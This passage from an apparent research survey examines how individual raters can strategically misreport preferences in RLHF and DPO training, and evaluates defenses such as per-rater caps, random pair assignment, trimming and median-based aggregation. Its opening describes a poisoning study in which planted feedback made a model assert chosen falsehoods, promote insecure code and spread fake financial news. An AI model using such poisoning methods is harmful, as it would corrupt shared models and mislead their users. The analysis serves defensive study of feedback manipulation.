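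In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied users who try to change a shared model with their feedback. They mainly trained Zephyr-7B-beta using KTO, a method that learns from separate positive and negative ratings. To find the most that such feedback could achieve, they wrote the harmful examples themselves and made them 10% of a 2,000-example training set. The examples promoted insecure code, fake financial news and false claims about invented creatures. The trained model chose the intended falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice trials and gave it in 93% of open-ended ones. Its score on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning barely changed, from 63.2% to 62.9%.

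Ordinary users can't write training examples directly, but Hillel and colleagues report that a single user who could only write prompts and rate the model's answers also planted false claims, using hundreds of interactions. The attack worked under DPO as well.

One person can easily influence what a model learns about invented creatures, because nobody else has given feedback on them. The experiments are less informative about questions on which many people give feedback, such as how cautious medical advice should be, because honest users would offset much of one person's influence.

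### What one rater could achieve

A self-interested rater has much less choice over which labels to flip than the researchers had. The safety data used by Wu and colleagues come from a larger dataset of about 330,000 question–answer pairs, labeled by only 70 people. The average annotator therefore supplied about 1.4% of the labels, well above the 0.3% that the researchers flipped to promote a target in the reward model. But if the platform had assigned comparisons at random and each had one label, that annotator would have seen only one or two of the 90 comparisons whose labels the researchers flipped. The annotator could flip other labels, but this would probably have less effect on the target.

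Individual raters often supply an even smaller share of the labels. *RE-PO* (2025) reports that the MultiPref dataset has 227 annotators, so each supplied 0.44% of the labels on average. One of them could have little effect by using the same method as an experiment that changed several percent of the data, unless the changes concerned a narrow topic that few others labeled.

Raters also don't know which labels matter most. Pathmanathan and colleagues compared the most influential 0.5% of the data for three models and found a 22% overlap between Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, but almost none between either of them and Llama 2 7B. A rater who worked out the best labels to change for one model might therefore choose badly for another. Wu and colleagues found that success declined fairly slowly when the attacker could see only part of the dataset, which suggests that an attacker doesn't need complete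 knowledge of it. They tested this only on the robot and Atari tasks.

The experiments make misreporting look harder than it is in one respect. Wu and colleagues usually tried to raise the worst response above the others or push the best one below them. A rater with a smaller aim, such as helping a response that is already close to first place or making the model's answers slightly shorter, could need to change far fewer labels.

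Several predictions remain untested in language models:

- **Exaggeration.** No experiment started with noisy, sincere answers from raters with known preferences and made some of the raters perfectly consistent. The length experiment comes closest, but its flips did not come from individual raters.
- **Burying and backing a second choice.** Researchers have lowered the reward of a chosen response, but they have not measured whether a rater with a known ranking would prefer the resulting policy.
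- **Many strategic raters.** No experiment let raters respond to one another's reports, so there is no evidence on whether they would reach the predicted equilibria.

Testing whether misreporting benefits raters would require measuring their preferences separately, then training one model on their sincere answers and another on the answers they give when trying to change the result. The test would then compare how much each rater likes the two models.

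## Changes to training that reduce the gain

A stronger KL penalty usually reduces what a rater gains by misreporting, but it also makes the model less responsive to honest raters. A developer can instead limit how much each rater contributes, control who sees which pairs, change the loss, or combine the raters' answers differently. (The worked examples are original calculations, as are the criticisms of the trimming bound and of the welfare theorem for the median method.)

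### Capping each rater's share

On the earlier pair, where the other raters choose A 40% of the time, a rater who always chooses A must supply more than a sixth of the comparisons to put A ahead. Capping each rater at 10% of a pair's comparisons therefore stops any single rater from changing the winner of this pair.

Two such raters can defeat the cap. Suppose each supplies 10% of the comparisons and would honestly favor A 70% of the time, while the other 80% of comparisons favor A 40% of the time. The pooled frequency is 0.46 if both are honest, 0.49 if one exaggerates and 0.52 if both do, which puts A ahead. They don't need to coordinate, because exaggerating is each one's best choice. Under a 1% cap, it would take 17 exaggerating raters to put A ahead, but one person with 17 accounts could still do it.

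A cap also gives less protection on close pairs. With a cap of $c$, a single exaggerating rater can still put A ahead if the others choose it more often than

$$\frac{1/2-c}{1-c},$$

which is 44.4% for a 10% cap.

Capping each rater's share of the comparisons means discarding data. If one rater supplied 20 of 100 comparisons, the developer has to discard 12 of those 20 to meet the 10% cap, which raises the variance of the estimated reward gap by about 14%. The cap also reduces a sincere rater's influence by the same proportion as it reduces an exaggerating rater's gain.

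### Putting several raters on each pair

A 10% cap on each rater's share of a pair's labels is impossible with fewer than ten raters, and most pairs in reward datasets have only one. With five raters per pair, one rater's vote decides the majority only if the other four split evenly. If each of those four independently chooses A 40% of the time, this happens on 35% of pairs. A rater who labels ten pairs would then decide the majority on about 3.5 of them. With one rater per pair, they would decide all ten. If all five raters choose A at that same 40% rate, they would agree unanimously on only about 9% of pairs, so DPO would have a finite best-fitting reward gap on the rest.

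With a fixed budget, however, collecting five labels per pair instead of one means a fifth as many pairs. Collecting more labels per pair also does not reduce the effect of misreports on a feature that recurs across prompts. A rater who supplies 1% of all labels and always picks the shorter response still supplies 1% of the evidence about length. To reduce that share, the developer needs more raters or fewer labels from this one.

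Repeated labels help a developer estimate which raters are reliable. On two image compression datasets, a method developed by Aczel and colleagues found the reference winner 77% and 61% of the time, compared with 57% and 24% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. They report that the method needs both several raters and many comparisons from each to tell reliable raters from unreliable ones.

Weighting workers by reliability handles careless reports better than strategic ones. Hao and Duan analyze Hedge, a scheme that reduces a worker's weight exponentially as their squared errors accumulate, and conclude that a worker with a strong preference can get more weight by exaggerating.

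### Assigning pairs at random

Random assignment prevents raters from concentrating their labels where they matter most. In a dataset with 1,000 pairs and 100 labels per pair, a rater who supplies 1,000 labels and can choose the pairs could put 20 labels on each of 50 pairs, or 20% of the data on those pairs. Random assignment would give the same rater about one label per pair, or 1%. With that share, exaggeration can put A ahead only if the other raters are within about half a percentage point of an even split.

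Randomly assigning pairs to raters may send specialized questions to people who can't judge the answers. The developer also has to stop raters from skipping pairs or writing their own prompts, which makes the data less representative of what people ask.

*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) found that choosing pairs at random uses a limited labeling budget inefficiently. Its best method, which combines a Swiss-style tournament with a preference for informative comparisons, performed significantly better. A developer can choose pairs with such a method and still assign them to raters at random. But an early misreport could then affect which pairs later raters see, as it can when developers collect comparisons in rounds.

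### Changing the instructions or the loss

A developer can eliminate the gain from exaggerating on a pair by asking every rater to always name the response they think is better. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the difference between the results of training on noisy choices and those of a vote nobody can manipulate shrinks exponentially as raters become more consistent. But the labels then no longer show how strongly raters prefer a response.

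Other methods keep noisy labels but correct for mistakes. Suppose the developer believes that a fraction $f$ of the labels were flipped at random. If $\ell(v)$ is the ordinary loss when the recorded winner has an estimated reward advantage of $v$, the noise-adjusted loss is

$$\frac{(1-f)\,\ell(v)-f\,\ell(-v)}{1-2f}.$$

On a single pair, this has the same effect as replacing the pooled frequency $P$ with $(P-f)/(1-2f)$, which exactly undoes random flips on average but magnifies deliberate misreports. With $f=0.3$, an exaggeration that moves the pooled frequency from 0.46 to 0.52 moves the adjusted frequency from 0.40 to 0.55. With $\beta=1$ and a uniform reference policy, the rater gains 2.5 times as much from this exaggeration as without the adjustment.

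A bounded loss, such as $1-\sigma(v)$, reduces the influence of labels that the model considers very unlikely. If the model gives A a 90% chance of winning, a vote for B pulls on the reward gap with a force of 0.9 under the ordinary loss and 0.09 under this one. That might seem to protect strong responses from burying. On a single pair, however, the average bounded loss is

$$P+(1-2P)\,\sigma(\Delta),$$

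which is lowest when the gap is infinite in favor of the majority's choice. An exaggerating rater who isn't pivotal gains nothing, but one who is pivotal takes the fully trained model from never producing A to always producing it. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, argue more generally that choosing a loss means choosing a voting rule. In this case, the bounded loss replaces an average with a majority vote.

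### Removing the most influential pairs

In their paper on robust DPO, Yang and colleagues remove the comparisons whose labels could do the most damage, without trying to identify which ones an attacker flipped. They rank the pairs by $\beta$ times the size of the feature difference and delete the top $K$, where $K$ is the largest number of flips the developer expects. A softer version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight.

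They prove that after any $K$ or fewer flips, the gradient of the trimmed loss differs from that of ordinary DPO on clean data by at most

$$b+\frac{K\delta}{N-K}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of comparisons, $\delta$ is the largest remaining score, and $b$ is the change that trimming itself causes in the clean gradient. Dividing by the curvature gives the limit on parameter changes mentioned earlier, and half the square of that limit bounds the KL divergence between the two policies. The result assumes a policy linear in fixed features and training that stays within a bounded region. It does not hold if the developer sets $K$ too low.

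This guarantee does not show that trimming helps. Without trimming, $K$ flips can shift the gradient by at most the sum of the $K$ largest scores divided by $N$. The bound on $b$ that a developer can compute from the scores already includes that whole amount, so trimming always weakens the computable guarantee.

Trimming can even increase the effect of a flip. Suppose a dataset has 400 comparisons whose responses differ by 100 words and 100 comparisons whose responses differ by 400 words, with both groups evenly split. Flipping a 400-word comparison moves the weight on length by 0.008, and flipping a 100-word comparison moves it by 0.002. If the developer trims all the 400-word comparisons, flipping a 100-word comparison moves the weight by 0.010, because the trimmed pairs provided most of the evidence about length.

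Yang and colleagues tested these methods on 160,000 comparisons of Reddit responses, with linear policies rather than full language models. They flipped 30% of the labels either at random, on the pairs with the largest feature differences, or on pairs chosen to push the policy toward a particular target. One existing method they tested, a distributionally robust version of DPO, has the same minimum as the bounded loss above under their settings.

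| Method | Random flips | Flips on largest differences | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Noise-adjusted loss | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Distributionally robust DPO | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| Trimming | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft trimming | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Parameter penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming and penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

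*KL divergence from the policy trained on clean labels. Lower is better.*

The noise-adjusted loss was the best method against random flips and the worst against targeted ones, which is consistent with the single-pair calculation. Trimming was very effective when it removed exactly the flipped pairs. It did slightly worse than ordinary DPO against targeted flips because it removed only 42% of the flipped pairs, along with many clean ones. Most of the improvement against targeted flips comes from the parameter penalty.

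On clean data, trimming does no harm if the developer correctly sets $K=0$. If the developer wrongly expects 48,000 flips, trimming moves the policy 0.018 from the one trained normally, and soft trimming moves it 0.007. The parameter penalty alone moves it 0.069.

These drawbacks matter more when there are few misreports. In smaller tests on three datasets with 5% of labels flipped, the methods with a parameter penalty produced policies at least twice as far from the clean policy as ordinary DPO did. One rater in a large dataset usually supplies well under 5% of the labels, so these defenses could easily do more harm than the misreports they guard against.

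### Taking the median rater's weights

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method designed specifically for self-interested raters. Suppose there are $k$ raters, each of whom makes $n$ comparisons, and the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features. The method has four steps:

1. Fit a separate Bradley–Terry model to each rater's choices, giving estimated weights $\hat\theta_i$.
2. Form a confidence set around each estimate, containing every $\theta$ for which $\|\hat\theta_i-\theta\|_{\Sigma_i}$ is at most about $\sqrt{(d+\log(k/\delta))/n}$. The matrix $\Sigma_i$ averages $xx^\top$ over the rater's comparisons, where $x$ is the feature difference, and $\|v\|_{\Sigma_i}=\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma_i v}$. The set is therefore narrow in directions that the comparisons tested well. Here $\delta$ is the permitted chance of error.
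3. Take one weight vector from each set and find the median weight on each feature. Doing this for every possible combination gives a set of medians.
4. For each policy, find the lowest average reward that any of these medians assigns to it. Choose the policy for which this worst case is best.

The median limits exaggeration because it doesn't change when an extreme value moves further out. In the earlier example, one of ten raters made A the winner by inflating the average of the raters' separate reward gaps, but the median gap would have stayed at $-0.41$. Likewise, when one rater claimed a weight of 9 on a feature that nobody valued, the median weight would have stayed at zero.

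#### The bound on the gain

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a rater gains no more from misreporting than

$$C\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},\qquad \kappa_i=\max_\pi\bigl\|\mathbb E[\phi(x,\pi(x))]\bigr\|_{\Sigma_i^{-1}}.$$

In the definition of $\kappa_i$, $x$ is a prompt and $\phi(x,\pi(x))$ contains the features of the policy's response. $\kappa_i$ is large if some policy could produce features that the rater's comparisons barely tested. Up to a logarithmic factor, the bound is of order $\kappa_i\sqrt{d/n}$, so halving it requires four times as many comparisons per rater.

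The constant $C$ can be large because it includes a factor of $2+e^{BL}+e^{-BL}$, where $B$ and $L$ are the maximum lengths of the weight and feature vectors. Suppose there are ten features, each ranging from $-1$ to 1, the weight vector has length at most 1, and $\Sigma_i$ is the identity matrix for the comparisons. Then $\kappa_i=\sqrt{10}$ and the factor is about 26. For a rater with 1,470 comparisons, the average in Anthropic HH, the bound is 6.7 even without the logarithm and the remaining constants. This is uninformative, since no misreport could gain more than 6.3 in this example. Reducing the bound to a tenth of that maximum would take about 165,000 comparisons from each rater. The real gain may be far smaller, but we can't show that with this theorem and ordinary amounts of data.

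#### Why exact truthfulness fails

If the developer knew each rater's reported weights exactly, no rater could gain by misreporting them. With finite data, a rater with a weak preference can gain by making the sign of that preference clearer.

Suppose the policy can set a feature's average anywhere from $-1$ to 1, and two other raters have weights of $-1$ and 1. The third rater's true weight is 0.1, which makes it the median, but the confidence interval runs from $-0.1$ to 0.3. Any nonzero setting has a negative value in the worst case, so the method sets the feature to 0 and the third rater gains nothing. If they answer as though their weight were 0.5, the interval becomes 0.3 to 0.7, so the method sets the feature to 1 and they gain 0.1.

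Only raters whose weights are close to zero relative to the estimation error have this incentive to exaggerate, so the possible gain shrinks as data accumulate. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that such exaggeration doesn't hurt the group because it helps the method identify the right sign.

#### The box assumption

The guarantee requires that the average features of the available policies fill a hyperrectangle, a box with any number of dimensions, so that a policy can raise or lower each feature without affecting the range available for the others. The best policy then depends only on the sign of each median weight, and the raters effectively vote on each feature separately.

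For a single prompt, requiring a response at every corner of a box with $d$ dimensions is very restrictive, because the box has $2^d$ corners. Ten features that all vary would require at least 1,024 responses with exactly the right combinations. Real features are also linked, since a response can hardly be both as detailed and as short as possible.

When the assumption fails, a rater can gain by reversing the sign of a weight, even with unlimited data. In the earlier example, response $a$ has features $(1/2,1/2)$ and response $b$ has features $(3/4,0)$. Suppose three raters have weights $(1,0.2)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. The medians are $(0,0.2)$, so the method picks $a$, which is worth 0.60 to the first rater. If the first rater reports $(1,-0.1)$ instead, the medians become $(0,-0.1)$ and the method picks $b$, which is worth 0.75 to them.

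Adding a KL penalty also weakens the guarantee, because the policy then depends on the size of the median, not only its sign. If five raters' reward gaps are $-1$, $-0.5$, 0.2, 0.8 and 1.5, the median rater can raise the median from 0.2 to 0.8 by exaggerating. With $\beta=1$ and a uniform reference policy, the model's probability of producing A rises from 55% to 69%. The next-highest gap limits how far the rater can raise the median, whereas an average would have no such limit.

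Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without an assumption such as the box, any fully truthful method can do $k$ times worse than the best policy. Even with that assumption, their bound on the median method's welfare loss has a term proportional to $k/\sqrt n$. If the number of raters doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep that term the same.

The median has another drawback on questions with a correct answer. Hao and Duan prove that even when every worker is truthful, the median's average loss relative to the most accurate worker doesn't go to zero over time, because the median never gives that worker full weight.

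### The effect on sincere minorities

Methods that limit extreme or unusual reports can also discount people who sincerely hold unusual views. Suppose 70% of raters slightly dislike a feature, with a weight of $-0.1$, and the other 30% like it a lot, with a weight of 1. The average weight is 0.23, but in a large group the median is $-0.1$. If the feature can range from $-1$ to 1, a method that uses the median weight sets it to $-1$, which gives an average utility of $-0.23$. Setting it to 1 would give $+0.23$.

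This example also contradicts the claim by Kleine Buening and colleagues that their method approaches the best policy as the number of raters and the amount of data increase. Their proof treats the median as converging to the mean, but it doesn't when preferences are this skewed.

Reliability weights can have a similar effect. The model used by Aczel and colleagues can't represent someone who consistently prefers the opposite of the shared ranking, so such a rater appears to be guessing. If the model estimates that they guess 80% of the time, their vote for a response with a 30% chance of winning has a weight of 0.13, compared with 0.85 for the reliable rater who voted for the favorite in the earlier example. In the unscreened image data, raters' estimated quality correlated with their agreement with the final ranking at 0.72. Some of the dissenters were probably careless, but disagreement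 alone can't show which ones.

Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, propose a peer agreement framework to encourage honesty and effort. They hope to prove that it has the incentive properties they want. A scheme that simply rewarded agreement would give people who sincerely disagree with the majority a reason to copy it.

Ordinary pooled training only partly protects minorities from strategic voting. In the 70–30 example, on a pair that differs by one unit of the feature, sincere answers favor the minority's choice 55% of the time. If everyone exaggerates, this falls to 30%, so the minority would lose its lead even without the median method. However, with $\beta=1$ and a uniform reference policy, pooled training would still give the minority its preferred response 30% of the time.

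It is better to choose defenses that don't depend on which response a rater prefers. Caps on each rater's share of the data and random assignment treat dissent and agreement alike, and so does trimming, because its scores don't depend on the labels. A cap can still hurt a minority if one busy rater is its only representative, but the developer can recruit more people from that group instead of raising the cap.

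Developers can also stop trying to satisfy everyone with one policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* lists personalization and MaxMin-RLHF among the alternatives, although raters can manipulate MaxMin-RLHF too. If each person gets a model trained only on their own choices, exaggeration can't hurt anyone else. But training a separate model for each group leaves the same incentives within the group. A rater who supplies 0.1% of the whole dataset would supply 10% of the data for a group that contributes 1% of the dataset. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* also cautions that changing the electorate does not by itself fix the problems of aggregation.
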